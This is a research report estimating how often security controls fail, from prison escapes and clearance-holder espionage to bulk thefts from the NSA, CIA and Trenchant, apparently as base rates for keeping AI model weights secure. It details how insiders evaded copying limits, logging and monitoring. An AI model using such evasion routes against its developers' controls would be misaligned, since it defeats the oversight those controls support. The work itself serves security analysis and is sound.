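Mistaken releases were almost 14 times as common as escapes. They happen through clerical errors, such as when staff miscalculate a sentence or mislay a warrant. Walls and guards don't prevent them, because staff let the prisoner out themselves. The latest year's count of 192 will probably rise, because late reports raised the previous year's from 258 to 312. The same percentage increase would bring the latest count to about 230. Staff recorded the extra 54 cases more than two months after the year ended,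 perhaps because nobody looks for a prisoner whose papers say he should have been released.

Only two Category A prisoners have escaped in the past 29 years, one in the year to March 2012 and one in the following year. If there were 1,000 Category A prisoners on average, a little over 1% of today's prison population, the escape rate was about 1 in 14,500 per year. With only two escapes, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 1 in 4,000 and 1 in 120,000. The figure of 1,000 is an assumption, but escapes would be rare even if it were much lower. If the whole country had held only 168 Category A prisoners, the number in Long Lartin in 2024, the rate would be about 1 in 2,400.

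The most secure American prison, the federal supermax in Florence, Colorado, has a similar record, with no escapes in the first three decades after it opened in 1994. If it held 400 men on average, that is 12,000 prisoner-years, which is still consistent with a true rate as high as one escape per 4,000 prisoner-years. Prisoners do sometimes escape from maximum-security prisons below the supermax level. In 2015 two murderers got out of the Clinton Correctional Facility in New York with tools that a prison employee had smuggled in for them.

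### Why contraband gets in but prisoners don't get out

Part of the explanation is that a prisoner is large and staff know exactly how many there should be. They count prisoners several times a day, so they usually discover an escape within hours and can start looking. Ten of the 14 people who escaped in 2025-26 were no longer at large after 30 days. Counts don't reveal smuggled phones, so staff have to search for them, and a prisoner may have been using a phone for months before they find it.

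Prisons also have to let in food, post, staff and visitors every day, and any of them could bring contraband. Relatively few prisoners leave on a given day, and staff can watch each one closely. All of the year's escapes happened on escorts, when the prisoner had to be outside the walls.

Far more people also try to smuggle drugs into prison than try to escape. About 40,000 prisoners in England and Wales had an identified drug problem in April 2025, according to the National Audit Office. A supplier can lose several parcels and still make money. A prisoner who tries to escape may get only one chance, needs somewhere to go afterwards, and faces a longer sentence if the attempt fails.

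Low escape rates therefore don't prove that walls are hard to get over, because the published figures cover neither failed attempts nor prisoners who never tried. Open prisons have no secure barrier, yet only 78 prisoners walked out in 2025-26. Prisoners there often expect to be released before long. That is much less true of Category A men. Many of them face long sentences, and some have wealthy or violent friends outside, so their low escape rate is better evidence that the barriers work.

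A rival explanation is that prisons try harder to stop escapes. British history gives this some support. In 1994 and 1995, nine men escaped from two high-security prisons, Whitemoor and Parkhurst, within four months. The government tightened security, and only two Category A prisoners have escaped since the present count began. Stopping drugs has had a lower priority. HMPPS recorded growing numbers of drone sightings for six years before it added a specific drone risk to its risk register in January 2025, and some prisons have left windows insecure for longer than they would probably leave a hole in the outer wall.

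But effort probably can't explain most of the difference. Across all prisons in England and Wales, staff find drugs about 1,900 times as often as a prisoner escapes. The comparison is crude, but California's intensive programme cut failed drug tests by only 23%, and even in Long Lartin's better year 8% of random tests were positive. A prison might achieve more by searching every employee on every shift, permanently ending contact visits and rebuilding its windows, but it would need many more staff and would cut prisoners off from their families. No programme described here did all of this at once, so nobody knows how close such a prison could get to eliminating drugs.

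## How often do people with security clearances leak or sell secrets?

Governments protect secrets mainly by choosing whom to trust, whereas prisons rely on searches. In the United States, an agency grants a security clearance if investigators find nothing disqualifying in a person's background. After that, hardly anyone checks what the person carries home. Based on known cases, about one in 3 million clearance holders begins spying each year. Agencies report about one leak a year for every 83,000 holders.

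### How many people hold clearances?

On 1 October 2019, 4,243,937 people were eligible to see classified American information, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Fiscal Year 2019 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* (2020). Of these, 2,949,756 had access. The others, such as some people in military support jobs, might need access at short notice. About 1.4 million of the total were eligible for top secret material.

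The government has counted clearance holders systematically only since 2010. The total was 4.9 million in October 2012, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Number of Security Cleared Personnel Grew in 2012*. It reached 5.1 million a year later and then fell to just over 4 million in 2016 (Federation of American Scientists, 2018). Much of that fall was among people who held clearances but had no access to secrets. In 2014 the total dropped by 635,000, but the number with access dropped by only 164,000, according to the federation's *Security-Cleared Population Declined by 12% Last Year* (2015).

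An average of 4.5 million clearance holders fits the official counts since 2011, but it is an assumption for the 1990s and 2000s. The number may have been higher at some points in the Cold War than it was in 2012.

### Three ways to count failures

The table divides three counts of failures by the number of person-years, at 4.5 million a year.

| What is counted | Period | Number | Person-years | Rate per person-year |
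|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearance holders who began spying | 1990–2015 | 37 | 117 million | 1 in 3.2 million |
| Leaks that agencies referred to the Justice Department | 2009–2020 | 649 | 54 million | 1 in 83,000 |
| People prosecuted for leaking to the press | 2009–2020 | About 16 | 54 million | 1 in 3.4 million |

The spying figure comes from *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017), a study for a Defense Department research centre. It covers 209 Americans. Most were convicted, but some defected, died or made a deal with prosecutors. Sixty-seven began spying in 1990 or later. Of those, 29 had no clearance when they started, and one person's status is unknown. Many of the 29 had an accomplice with access or passed on unclassified information, so they don't belong in a rate for clearance holders. But six used secrets they remembered or had kept from an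 earlier job, and including them would raise the rate to 1 in 2.7 million.

The rate has also changed over time. Fifty clearance holders began spying in the 1980s, or about 1 in 900,000 a year if there were 4.5 million holders then too. Many were young servicemen trying to make money, and they often failed. Even since 1990, 19 of the 67 offenders failed to pass anything on.

The leak reports are "crimes reports", which agencies send to the Justice Department when someone may have illegally disclosed classified information. The annual figures that the department released to the Federation of American Scientists and to The Intercept, a news site, add up to 649. The prosecution figures come from The Intercept's *Trump Administration Referred a Record Number of Leaks for Criminal Investigation* (2021), which counts eight people prosecuted in Donald Trump's first term and about as many under Barack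 Obama. Only about three people had been prosecuted before Obama.

### Why the rates differ so much

Agencies referred about 40 leaks for every person prosecuted, mainly because investigators seldom find out who leaked. Agencies made 183 referrals between 2005 and 2009. The Federation of American Scientists' *FBI Found 14 Intel Leak Suspects in Past 5 Years* (2010) says the FBI opened 26 investigations and identified 14 suspects. Salon's *FBI uncovered 14 suspected leakers in five years* (2010) reported that prosecutors had charged none of them by June 2010.

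The Justice Department told Congress that most leak referrals didn't contain enough information to start an investigation, usually because the agency had failed to list everyone with authorised access to the leaked material. When the FBI had enough to open a case, it identified a suspect about half the time. Prosecutors may still decide not to charge a suspect, because a trial can confirm that a published secret is true and reveal other secrets. The prosecution rate is therefore a very poor measure of how often people leak.

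Referrals are a better measure, but they depend on how readily agencies report leaks. They rose from 18 in 2015 to 120 in 2017, which raises the rate from about 1 in 240,000 to 1 in 34,000. Part of the rise was real, since officials leaked a great deal about the investigation into Russian interference in the 2016 election. But the CIA made 75 of the 120 referrals, and 59% of those concerned leaks on which it had opened a file in an earlier year, up from 7% in the previous decade, according to The Intercept's *CIA Drove Spike in Media Leak Investigation Requests Under Trump* (2021). Without these older cases, the 2017 total would have been about 76. David Laufman, who supervised leak investigations at the Justice Department, told The Intercept that pressure from the White House had also produced more weak referrals.

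Each referral also represents a leak rather than a leaker, so the number of referrals can be higher or lower than the number of people who leaked. More than a dozen current and former officials spoke to USA Today about a secret surveillance programme, but the agency concerned made only one referral. Edward Snowden acted alone, but the National Security Agency made two referrals on the day The Guardian published its first story from his documents. A leak of one sentence can also count for as much as a leak of an archive of secret files.

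Some leaks never reach the Justice Department. A senior Pentagon official told The Intercept that the military much prefers to handle them within its own justice system. Agencies also don't refer disclosures that were authorised, accidental or minor, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2019). Officials sometimes give journalists secrets with their superiors' approval, and a reader of the resulting story can't tell this from an illegal leak. The law professor David Pozen found that political appointees also have considerable say over which leaks their agencies refer. The number of referrals therefore depends partly on which leaks senior officials objected to.

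The spying rate has a different weakness because spying is harder to detect than leaking to the press. When a newspaper prints a secret, the agency knows that someone has leaked it, even if it never finds out who. But a foreign intelligence service keeps quiet about the secrets it buys, so the agency may not know they were sold. Herbig says there are undoubtedly more spies than the public cases show. If 10% of spies were detected, for example, the true rate would be about 1 in 320,000 a year.

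### Leak cases in 2025 and 2026

The American government has recently put more effort into finding leakers. In April 2025 the director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, announced she had referred two people for prosecution, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker (2025). Two months later The Intercept (2025) reported that she appeared not to have followed through.

Prosecutors brought at least two leak cases in the first four months of 2026. In January a grand jury indicted Aurelio Luis Perez-Lugones, a Pentagon systems administrator, for allegedly passing classified information to a journalist (U.S. Press Freedom Tracker, *DOD contractor charged with leaking classified documents to reporter*, 2026). In April Courtney Williams, a former Army employee, appeared in court on four counts of disclosing national defence information (U.S. Press Freedom Tracker, *Army veteran charged under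 Espionage Act for sharing classified details*, 2026). The Freedom of the Press Foundation, which runs the tracker, says Williams was exposing sexual harassment and discrimination.

Prosecutions averaged 1.3 a year from 2009 to 2020. Two in four months is a faster rate, but two cases are too few to establish a trend. There is clearer evidence that the government is trying harder to find leakers. By July 2026 the Justice Department had issued 15 subpoenas and other legal orders to journalists or news outlets in 18 months, more than under either of the two previous administrations, according to the tracker's *Leak hunting with legal orders* (2026). Prosecutions could well rise as a result, even if people leak no more than before.

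### Better access, higher rates

A rate for all clearance holders includes many people who could steal little of value. Nearly a third of clearance holders in 2019 had no access to secrets. Of the 37 holders who began spying between 1990 and 2015, 26 had top secret clearances, though only about a third of all holders did in 2019. If the number of holders each year matched the 2019 counts, about 1 in 1.4 million people with top secret clearances began spying each year, compared with 1 in 6.8 million other clearance holders.

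Buyers probably want top secret material more, which would explain the gap, but investigators may also watch people with top secret clearances more closely. Leak reports are similarly concentrated. The CIA employs a small share of clearance holders but made more than 64% of all referrals between 2007 and 2019. The leakers weren't necessarily CIA staff, since other agencies and congressional committees also read CIA intelligence. Still, an average across 4 million clearance holders probably understates the risk from someone who handles a government's most valuable secrets.

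### Who does it, and why

Most known offenders volunteered. *The Resource Exfiltration Project* (Jaros, Rhyner and colleagues, 2019) studied 83 people convicted of taking Defense Department material without permission, all arrested after November 1985. Forty-seven approached a recipient themselves, and recipients approached 24. Among spies who began in 1990 or later, Herbig counted 39 volunteers and 27 recruits. Family or friends, rather than a foreign intelligence service, recruited 11 of those 27.

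Volunteers may be easier to catch than recruits, so they could make up a smaller share of all spies than of those caught. The FBI watches the embassies they are likely to visit and sends undercover agents to people it suspects. At least 28 of the 83 offenders dealt with such an agent. Robert Hoffman, a retired Navy submarine specialist, received a letter that the FBI had written to look as if it came from Russia. He answered within hours and then delivered classified information three times. He counts as a spy in Herbig's study, though no foreign government received anything.

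Money was the most common motive in the study by Jaros and colleagues. It was a motive for 40 of the 79 people whose motives were known, followed by ideology (25), revenge (13) and the hope of a better career (13). Blackmail, real or perceived, was a motive for only five. The researchers saw little sign of debt and concluded that these people were greedy rather than desperate. Among Herbig's post-1990 spies, loyalty to another country or cause was the main motive for almost as many people (24) as money was (25).

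Of the 50 post-1990 spies whose payment is known, 34 received nothing, often because the authorities caught them before they could deliver. Poor pay has evidently not stopped people from spying, perhaps because they expect to do better than those who get caught.

Neither study measures how long people had worked in their jobs before they first offended, but their ages suggest that many had already worked for some years. The median age at first offense was 35 in the study by Jaros and colleagues, and half of Herbig's post-1990 spies were at least 40 when they began. Harold Nicholson joined the CIA in the 1980s and became a station chief and trainer before he started selling secrets to Russia in 1994. Only nine of the 83 Defense Department offenders appear to have sought a particular job in order to steal from it. There was no evidence of such a plan for the other 74, so most of them probably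 decided to steal after they were hired.

### How long before anyone notices?

Jaros and colleagues could work out the time from first offence to arrest for 79 people. It was two years or less for 32 of them (41%) and more than ten years for 11. Most were therefore arrested more than two years after their first offence, although the study's summary says that most careers lasted less than two years.

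Herbig found that long spying careers had become rarer. Among people who began before 1980, 37% spied for at least five years. The share fell to 26% for those who began in the 1980s and to 18% for those who began later. Herbig takes this as good news for counter-espionage, but part of the fall may come from the study's end date, because the study would not include someone who began in 2005 and stayed hidden until 2020.

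Espionage can take decades to come to light. Cuba recruited Marta Velazquez in 1983, before her career as a lawyer for several American agencies. The FBI learned of her in 2002 from Ana Montes, another Cuban agent whom Velazquez had helped recruit, but the case became public only in 2013. Walter Kendall Myers, a State Department analyst, spied for Cuba with his wife Gwendolyn for about 30 years before their arrest in 2009. Some people who began spying in the 2000s are probably still undiscovered, so the rate for 1990 to 2015 should rise as new cases come out.

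### What can vetting achieve?

Everyone with a clearance has passed vetting, so spies with clearances will have passed it however well it works. Their passing therefore doesn't show that vetting fails, though people sometimes argue that it does. To measure the effect of vetting, researchers would need to know how many rejected applicants would have become spies if cleared, which nobody can observe. In the public version of its report, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence also redacted the share of applicants whom intelligence agencies reject.

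Background investigators look for problems such as debt, heavy drinking and drug use, but these were uncommon among the 83 offenders. Twenty-one had a financial problem that could have counted against them, 12 had a problem with alcohol, and 12 had a problem with drugs. Perhaps such problems don't predict theft, or perhaps vetting had already kept out the applicants who had them. The study can't show which is true because it includes no rejected applicants and no honest employees.

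Vetting at entry can't be enough on its own, since most of these people seem to have turned later, so the government investigates clearance holders again at intervals. This sometimes works. Nicholson didn't pass a routine polygraph test 16 months after he started selling secrets, which led to the investigation that caught him. But one success doesn't give a catch rate, and the official statistics are little help because they can't fully separate new clearances from renewals among the 964,138 approvals recorded in the 2019 financial year.

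Spying is so rare that any such check is hard to use. If a yearly review wrongly flagged just 1% of honest clearance holders, it would flag about 42,000 people. On average, about 1.4 known spies have started spying each year. Even if the true number were 100 times higher and the review caught every one of them, more than 99% of the people it flagged would be innocent. Investigators would need other evidence to narrow the list.

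Colleagues and friends may provide some warning. In 32 of the 83 cases, someone noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest, and in 23 of those someone reported it. Twenty-one offenders had talked to someone uninvolved about what they were doing. A setback at work, such as a demotion or the loss of a clearance, contributed to 20 people's decisions. These signs appear early enough to be useful, but many honest employees also have setbacks or worry their colleagues, and the study doesn't report how many.

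Searching people at the door doesn't require judging their character. Jaros and colleagues knew how 45 of the offenders had removed material. Seventeen had carried it out in a container, usually a briefcase or gym bag, and seven had hidden it on their bodies. In 1985 a government commission recommended making all bags subject to search on the way in and out of Defense Department sites. The department didn't adopt the idea, presumably because it seemed impractical with more than 25,000 people passing through the Pentagon every day. Jaros and colleagues propose random searches instead, and fewer places where staff can print sensitive files. Bag searches might have caught some of the 17, but not the ten who used email or fax or the ten who memorised what they took.

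## How were large stores of digital secrets copied, and when was it noticed?

Official leak figures count a leaked sentence the same as a stolen archive. Stealing a weight file would be much more like stealing an archive, so the table lists the closest known cases since 2010. The times run from the first known copying until the organisation learned that its material had got out. Jack Teixeira took far less than the others, but his case matters because it happened on military systems years after the Pentagon had limited copying.

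| Case | Material | Access | Control missing or unused | Time until noticed | What revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chelsea Manning, US Army | Over 700,000 files | Intelligence analyst | Limits on copying to discs | About 5 months | An online contact reported her |
| Edward Snowden, NSA | About 1.5 million documents | Systems administrator, then analyst | A second person for data transfers | About 11 months | Newspaper stories |
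| Harold Martin, NSA and other agencies | Paper and digital files, amount disputed | Contractor with top secret clearance | Effective checks at exits | Nearly 20 years | An FBI search |
| The Shadow Brokers, NSA | Hacking tools, amount unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Up to 3 years | The group published them |
| Vault 7, CIA | 180 gigabytes to 34 terabytes | Software developer | Activity monitoring, limits on portable drives | About a year | WikiLeaks announced it |
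| Jack Teixeira, Air National Guard | Over 40 images | IT specialist | Inspections, action by supervisors | About a year | The images spread online |
| Peter Williams, Trenchant | Eight parts of hacking tools | Senior executive | Limits on portable drives | About 2.5 years | A foreign broker was selling one |

### Thieves who already had access

Investigators have identified the thief in every case except the Shadow Brokers, and each one already worked for the organisation or on its systems.

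Manning, an Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, copied military reports onto discs inside a secure facility, took the discs to her living quarters and sent the reports to WikiLeaks, according to the Army's appeals court in *United States v. Manning*. She told an online contact that she hadn't needed to hide anything, because everyone carried music and film discs in and out. She also downloaded about 250,000 diplomatic cables. The total came to more than 700,000 files, according to MPR News' *Manning's conviction, 35-year sentence upheld* (2014).

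The government had deliberately widened access after the attacks of September 2001, which exposed gaps in how agencies shared information. Two Pentagon officials told the Senate that 400,000 to 500,000 Defense Department staff used SIPRNet, the secret network that Manning copied from (Takai and Ferguson, 2011, *Joint Statement for the Record*). Much of the data on it had few access controls or none. According to an Air Force order quoted by CBS News, unauthorised transfers "routinely occur on classified networks", so one more disc would hardly have stood out.

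Snowden ran computer systems in Hawaii for the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. According to the House Intelligence Committee's 2016 review, he began mass copying on 12 July 2012. His job included moving large numbers of files between servers, so the volume set off no alerts. A fellow administrator asked why his personal drive was unusually full, and Snowden gave a work reason. He later moved to a job in another building but went back to his old desk after hours to remove documents, although he no longer had any duties there.

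The committee concluded that fairly simple changes would have stopped the theft or greatly reduced it. The NSA could have detected bulk downloading automatically, disabled portable drives and discs for staff who didn't need them, and required two people for every transfer to a portable drive or disc.

Journalists have challenged the committee's report. The Intercept's *Newly Declassified House Intel Report on Snowden Is Rifled With Obvious Falsehoods* (2016) notes that the committee's start date is much earlier than Snowden has admitted and undermines his account of why he acted. His motives matter little here, and the Department of Defense Inspector General gives the technical account some support. It also puts the total at about 1.5 million documents and says he took them between August 2012 and May 2013. However, both accounts depend on the NSA's own reconstruction of events, and by August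 2016 newspapers had published or referred to less than 0.1% of the documents.

Martin worked for at least seven contractors at several agencies and took secret papers and digital files home from the late 1990s until August 2016, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Government Contractor Sentenced to Nine Years in Federal Prison*. Reuters' *NSA contractor sentenced to prison for huge theft of classified U.S. data* (2019) describes a theft from several agencies over two decades. Prosecutors first said he had 50 terabytes, but the US attorney later said the estimate had come down significantly, according to NTD's *Ex-NSA Contractor Sentenced to 9 Years for Stolen Documents*. Officials never found proof that he had shared any of it.

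Williams had the most authority of the six. He was an executive at Trenchant, a contractor that writes hacking tools for the American government and its allies. *Former Trenchant Exec Sold Stolen Code to Russian Buyer* (Zetter, 2025) uses court papers to describe how he took code from the company's network on a portable drive and sold it to a Russian broker. The network had no internet connection, which protects against outsiders but didn't prevent an employee from using a drive. He stole eight components over three years and caused a loss of $35 million, according to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*.

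According to Zetter's *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything*, the FBI told Trenchant in October 2024 that a foreign broker had some of its tools. Williams became general manager that month and oversaw the company's internal inquiry. The inquiry found no compromise of the network, except that a former employee had improperly connected an isolated device to the internet. The company later fired another employee. Colleagues said the company suspected that employee of the theft, which the employee denies. In June 2025, while the FBI was still investigating, Williams sold another stolen tool under a $500,000 contract. He confessed that August, about ten months after the company learned of the leak.

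### The CIA's missing logs

The CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017), which reviews the Vault 7 theft, is the most useful document on any of these cases because the CIA wrote it for its own leaders rather than for a court or the public. It concludes that an employee stole between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes from a software development network in spring 2016. A jury convicted Joshua Schulte, a former CIA programmer, in 2022. His lawyers wrote in the *Schulte sentencing memo* (2024) that this was his first arrest, so a criminal record check would not have flagged him. But the task force admitted that the CIA had failed to recognise warning signs about people with access to its secrets, or to act on them in a coordinated way.

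The CIA's highest estimate of how much data was stolen is nearly 190 times its lowest. The task force couldn't narrow the range because the network lacked user activity monitoring and proper server logs. The lowest estimate is about a ninth of the size of the Kimi K3 weights, and the highest is more than 20 times their size. An organisation with logs this poor could not have told whether someone had taken a file as large as those weights.

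Users also shared administrator passwords, could read old data indefinitely, and faced no effective limits on portable drives. Most of the sensitive hacking tools were not kept apart from one another. Yet the network had passed its certification and met every CIA requirement at the time. The CIA had protected its main office network better, but it largely left the security of specialised systems to the teams that ran them. The task force blamed a culture in which creativity and collaboration came before security.

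The "Gold" folder, which held final versions of the tools and their source code, may not have been stolen. The task force judged with moderate confidence that WikiLeaks didn't have it, partly because its size, "several terabytes, made it harder to export". This is the closest any of these cases comes to testing whether a large file is harder to steal. But the folder was also better protected than the rest of the network, so its size may not have been what prevented the theft. The other evidence was that WikiLeaks had published older code, although newer versions in the folder would have been easier to use. This suggests that WikiLeaks didn't have the folder, but the thief could have copied it without passing it on.

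### How the organisations found out

No organisation in the table learned of its loss through an alarm from its own monitoring. Manning's online contact went to the authorities. Snowden's employer started looking for him when he didn't return from leave, but the first newspaper story appeared two days later. The CIA learned of its loss from WikiLeaks, and Trenchant learned of its loss from the FBI. Politico reported in 2019 that the Russian security company Kaspersky had alerted the NSA to strange messages Kaspersky's researchers had received from Martin.

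These cases are a biased sample, because when monitoring catches someone before the files leave, there is no large loss and often no public case. They therefore can't be used to estimate how often monitoring works. When monitoring failed in these cases, it tended to keep failing until someone outside noticed.

The median time to discovery in the table is about a year, but this mostly reflects how long people waited before publishing. The CIA would have learned of the Vault 7 theft whenever WikiLeaks announced it, whether a month or five years later. The task force acknowledged that if the thief had acted for a foreign state and published nothing, "we might still be unaware of the loss". It added that the same was true of the vast majority of data on the CIA's specialised systems.

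The two people who kept or sold their material privately went undetected longest, Martin for almost 20 years and Williams for two and a half. Two cases are very few, but neither man had any reason to reveal his theft. Someone who stole model weights for a government or a competitor would have no reason to either, so such a theft would probably go unnoticed for longer than the year that the Snowden and Vault 7 thefts did.

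The Shadow Brokers case is harder to date. The group began publishing NSA hacking tools in August 2016, and criminals and states later used some of them in damaging attacks. The newest files in the first release dated from 2013, so someone may have copied the tools nearly three years before they were published. The NSA may have known about the loss before then without saying so. Nextgov's *NSA still vulnerable to insider threats, watchdog found* refers to a Russian link, but prosecutors have never publicly charged anyone with taking the tools. An insider may have copied them, or an NSA operator may have left them on an outside computer where someone else found them.

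### Bulk thefts per agency

An AI developer is more like a single agency with a few things that many people want than like the entire group of people with security clearances. The natural unit of comparison is therefore the agency-decade, or one agency over ten years.

Five known bulk thefts from the NSA or the CIA took place at least partly between 2010 and 2019. Four are in the table: Snowden, Martin, the Shadow Brokers and Vault 7. The fifth was by Nghia Pho, an NSA employee who removed "massive troves" of secret material, according to the Department of Justice's *Former NSA Employee Sentenced to Prison for Willful Retention*. That is 2.5 thefts per agency over the decade, or one every four years.

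| Agencies and period | Thefts | Agency-decades | Thefts per agency-decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA and CIA, 2010–2019 | 5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| The same, without Martin and Pho | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| NSA only, 2010–2019 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| CIA only, 2010–2019 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| NSA and CIA, 2000–2025 | 5 | 5.2 | 1 |
| All 17 US intelligence agencies, 2010–2019, with Manning | 6 | 17 | 0.35 |

The rate varies more than tenfold depending on the agency and period chosen. The highest figure covers only the agency with the worst known decade, and the 2010s stand out as a period to study because so much went wrong then. Starting the count in 2000 reduces the rate to 1, but the early 2000s are a weaker guide to the present because fewer secrets were stored on large, searchable networks. The figure for all 17 agencies is low partly because many of them hold less that a thief would want or are better at keeping quiet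 about their losses.

The count also depends on which cases are included. Martin and Pho were convicted of keeping secrets at home, not of giving them to anyone. It makes sense to include their cases because, for an AI developer, a copy of a model in an employee's house would already be a containment failure. The Shadow Brokers' tools might have come from one of the other thefts, in which case there were four separate thefts and the rate is 2. The count leaves out small leaks, such as that of Reality Winner, an NSA contractor with a top secret clearance (*Government's Sentencing Memorandum*) who leaked a single report.

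Even if all these choices were correct, five events would be too few for a precise rate. From chance alone, the underlying rate for the 2010s could plausibly be anywhere between 0.8 and 5.8 per agency-decade. The count also includes only known thefts, and the CIA's admission that it might have missed its own loss is a good reason to think the true number is higher.

### What changed after each loss

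The Pentagon reacted quickly to Manning's leaks. By November 2010 it had ordered its organisations to limit how many machines could move data off classified systems, to have two people handle each such transfer, and to develop monitoring for unusual behaviour, much as credit card companies look for fraud (Department of Defense, 2010). By March 2011 it had disabled writing to discs and drives on about 88% of SIPRNet machines, according to Takai and Ferguson. On most of those machines, software also reported unauthorised attempts to write.

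The remaining 12% kept the ability for operational reasons, under strict controls such as supervised kiosks. If the network had only one machine for every ten users, that would still be around 5,000 machines. Takai and Ferguson also warned that access controls could keep a financial analyst away from intelligence reports, but a general intelligence analyst, as Manning had been, would still need enormous amounts of data to do the job.

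Snowden began copying 16 months after that testimony. He took his documents from two classified networks other than SIPRNet. Although the NSA is part of the Defense Department, it had not applied the SIPRNet restriction on portable media to his workstation. His case is therefore weak evidence of how well the SIPRNet restrictions worked.

After Snowden's leaks, the NSA's director, Keith Alexander, ordered a two-person rule for data centres and equipment rooms. The agency drew up 40 security measures to complete by June 2015, and told Congress that month that it had completed 34. The Inspector General then visited four sites and examined seven of the measures that mattered most for controlling powerful users. The results, published internally in August 2016, were much less encouraging.

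| Measure | What the Inspector General found |
|---|---|
| New plan for system administration | Done |
| Count of system administrators | Done |
| Two-person access to data centres | Partly done |
| Two-stage login for administrators | Partly done |
| Technology to monitor powerful users | Not effectively done |
| Fewer users with special privileges | Not effectively done |
| Fewer people authorised to transfer data | Not effectively done |

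The two finished measures were a plan and a count, while those that would have restricted or monitored someone like Snowden were incomplete. At three of the four sites, inspectors also found server racks or other sensitive equipment unlocked inside the data centres. Government Executive (2017) listed two-person access among the steps the NSA had implemented, which is a more favourable account than the Inspector General's own. The sites weren't a random sample, so other NSA facilities may have done better or worse.

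When the NSA's inspector general published an overview of its audits in 2018, five years after Snowden's leaks, the agency was still not using the two-person rule properly, according to Nextgov's *NSA Hasn’t Implemented Post-Snowden Security Fixes, Audit Finds* (2018). The NSA had a large budget, expert staff and a strong incentive to fix the problem. But two-person control slows every routine task, and an equipment room needs enough authorised people on every shift.

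Martin went on stealing for three years after the NSA began its reforms. The CIA had seen the Manning and Snowden cases at other institutions, but its task force admitted that the agency had moved too slowly on safeguards "that we knew were necessary". The development network still had no effective control over portable drives at the time of the Vault 7 theft, almost six years after Manning's arrest.

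No bulk theft that began at the NSA or CIA after 2016 has come to light. If the rate of 2.5 had continued, the two agencies would have had about five more by now, and the chance of seeing none would have been less than one in a hundred. So either security has improved, the 2010s were unusually bad, or some thefts remain undiscovered. The last is possible, since Martin's theft went undetected for 20 years. The public record isn't enough to tell which of the three explanations is right.

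Teixeira's case is also consistent with improvement. He had access to top secret systems as an IT specialist in the Massachusetts Air National Guard. Over roughly a year until April 2023, he posted secrets to a small group on Discord, a chat platform. The images later spread much more widely, according to Good Morning America's *Air Force disciplines 15 airmen*. The Washington Times (2023) puts the number of images at more than 40, compared with Manning's 700,000 files. Limits on digital copying may have kept the number down, since he photographed printed pages. But he was trying to impress friends, not hand over an archive, and he might not have taken more even if he could.

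Supervision failed in his case. The Air Force disciplined 15 people after an internal investigation found that members of his unit hadn't taken required steps, such as adequately inspecting their work areas. Investigators found no evidence that his supervisors knew about the leaks themselves.

At Trenchant, Williams began stealing in 2022, 12 years after Manning, and used a portable drive. The limits on removable media that the Pentagon adopted within a year of Manning's arrest would have blocked that route if the company had applied them to its executives too. The later cases give little reason to doubt that such limits work where organisations enforce them, but they suggest strongly that organisations won't enforce them everywhere, or against senior people.

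### Nuclear weapons and nuclear material

Nuclear weapons have had stricter protection than any of these files. American rules require two authorised people to be present whenever anyone is with a weapon, and each must know enough to recognise a wrong or unauthorised act by the other. Every weapon has a serial number, and staff count the stockpile item by item.

There is no confirmed theft of a complete nuclear weapon from any country. For the United States alone, declassified stockpile figures add up to roughly a million weapon-years since 1945. With no thefts in that time, the true rate is unlikely to be above 1 in 330,000 per weapon-year. The record is less impressive when measured per decade, as for the intelligence agencies, because no thefts in eight decades is compatible with a rate of up to about 0.4 per decade. That is still well below the 2.5 per decade for the NSA and CIA.

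The system for controlling nuclear weapons does make mistakes. The American military has lost several nuclear bombs in accidents and never recovered them, although it knew straight away that they were gone. In August 2007 an Air Force crew in North Dakota mistakenly loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a bomber, and another crew flew them to Louisiana. Several people had skipped checks that would have caught the error, and about 36 hours passed before anyone realised that the warheads had left their bunker. That was still much faster than the CIA, which took about a year to notice the theft of its hacking tools.

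Plutonium and highly enriched uranium have a weaker record because staff have to weigh and measure them rather than count them. Some always sticks to pipes or ends up in waste, and every measurement has some error. In 1996, the US Department of Energy reported publicly that the country had made or acquired 111.4 tonnes of plutonium over 50 years and that it could not account for 2.8 tonnes. The department attributed the gap to measurement and record-keeping, not theft. That is probably right, but 2.8 tonnes is enough for hundreds of bombs, and the accounts alone can't rule out the loss of a few kilograms.

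A Russian engineer, Leonid Smirnov, took advantage of this kind of uncertainty in 1992. He stole about 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from the plant where he worked, in amounts small enough to pass as normal production losses. The plant never noticed, and police caught him by chance when they arrested some acquaintances for an unrelated theft. Authorities have recorded roughly 20 cases of stolen or missing plutonium or highly enriched uranium since the early 1990s, most involving small amounts. In most of these cases, nobody had reported the material missing before police seized it.

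Weapons are also easier to protect than files because a bomb is heavy, few people could use or sell one, and the next count will show that it is missing. Copying a file doesn't change the count, so item-by-item accounting can detect a copy only if the organisation records each time someone reads or moves the file. The CIA failed to do this on its development network.

Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who worked on the first atomic bombs at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945. The leak left no bomb missing, and American codebreakers identified him as a suspect only in 1949, when they deciphered old Soviet messages. By then the Soviet Union had tested a bomb of nearly the same design.

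## How many export-controlled AI chips have been smuggled to China?

Like nuclear weapons, AI servers are physical objects with serial numbers, but nobody regularly counts them once they have left the United States. Estimates of smuggling therefore rest on court cases, news reports and assumptions about what those have missed. The most detailed estimate comes from *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing power. Its median estimate is that smugglers had brought the computing power of about 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China.

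### What the rules forbid

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring a licence to export the most powerful AI chips to China, which it would refuse by default. A year later it tightened the rules and blocked sales to companies headquartered in China wherever they operate. In April 2025 it added the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules, to the controls. It lifted that restriction in July, but China then restricted H20 imports.

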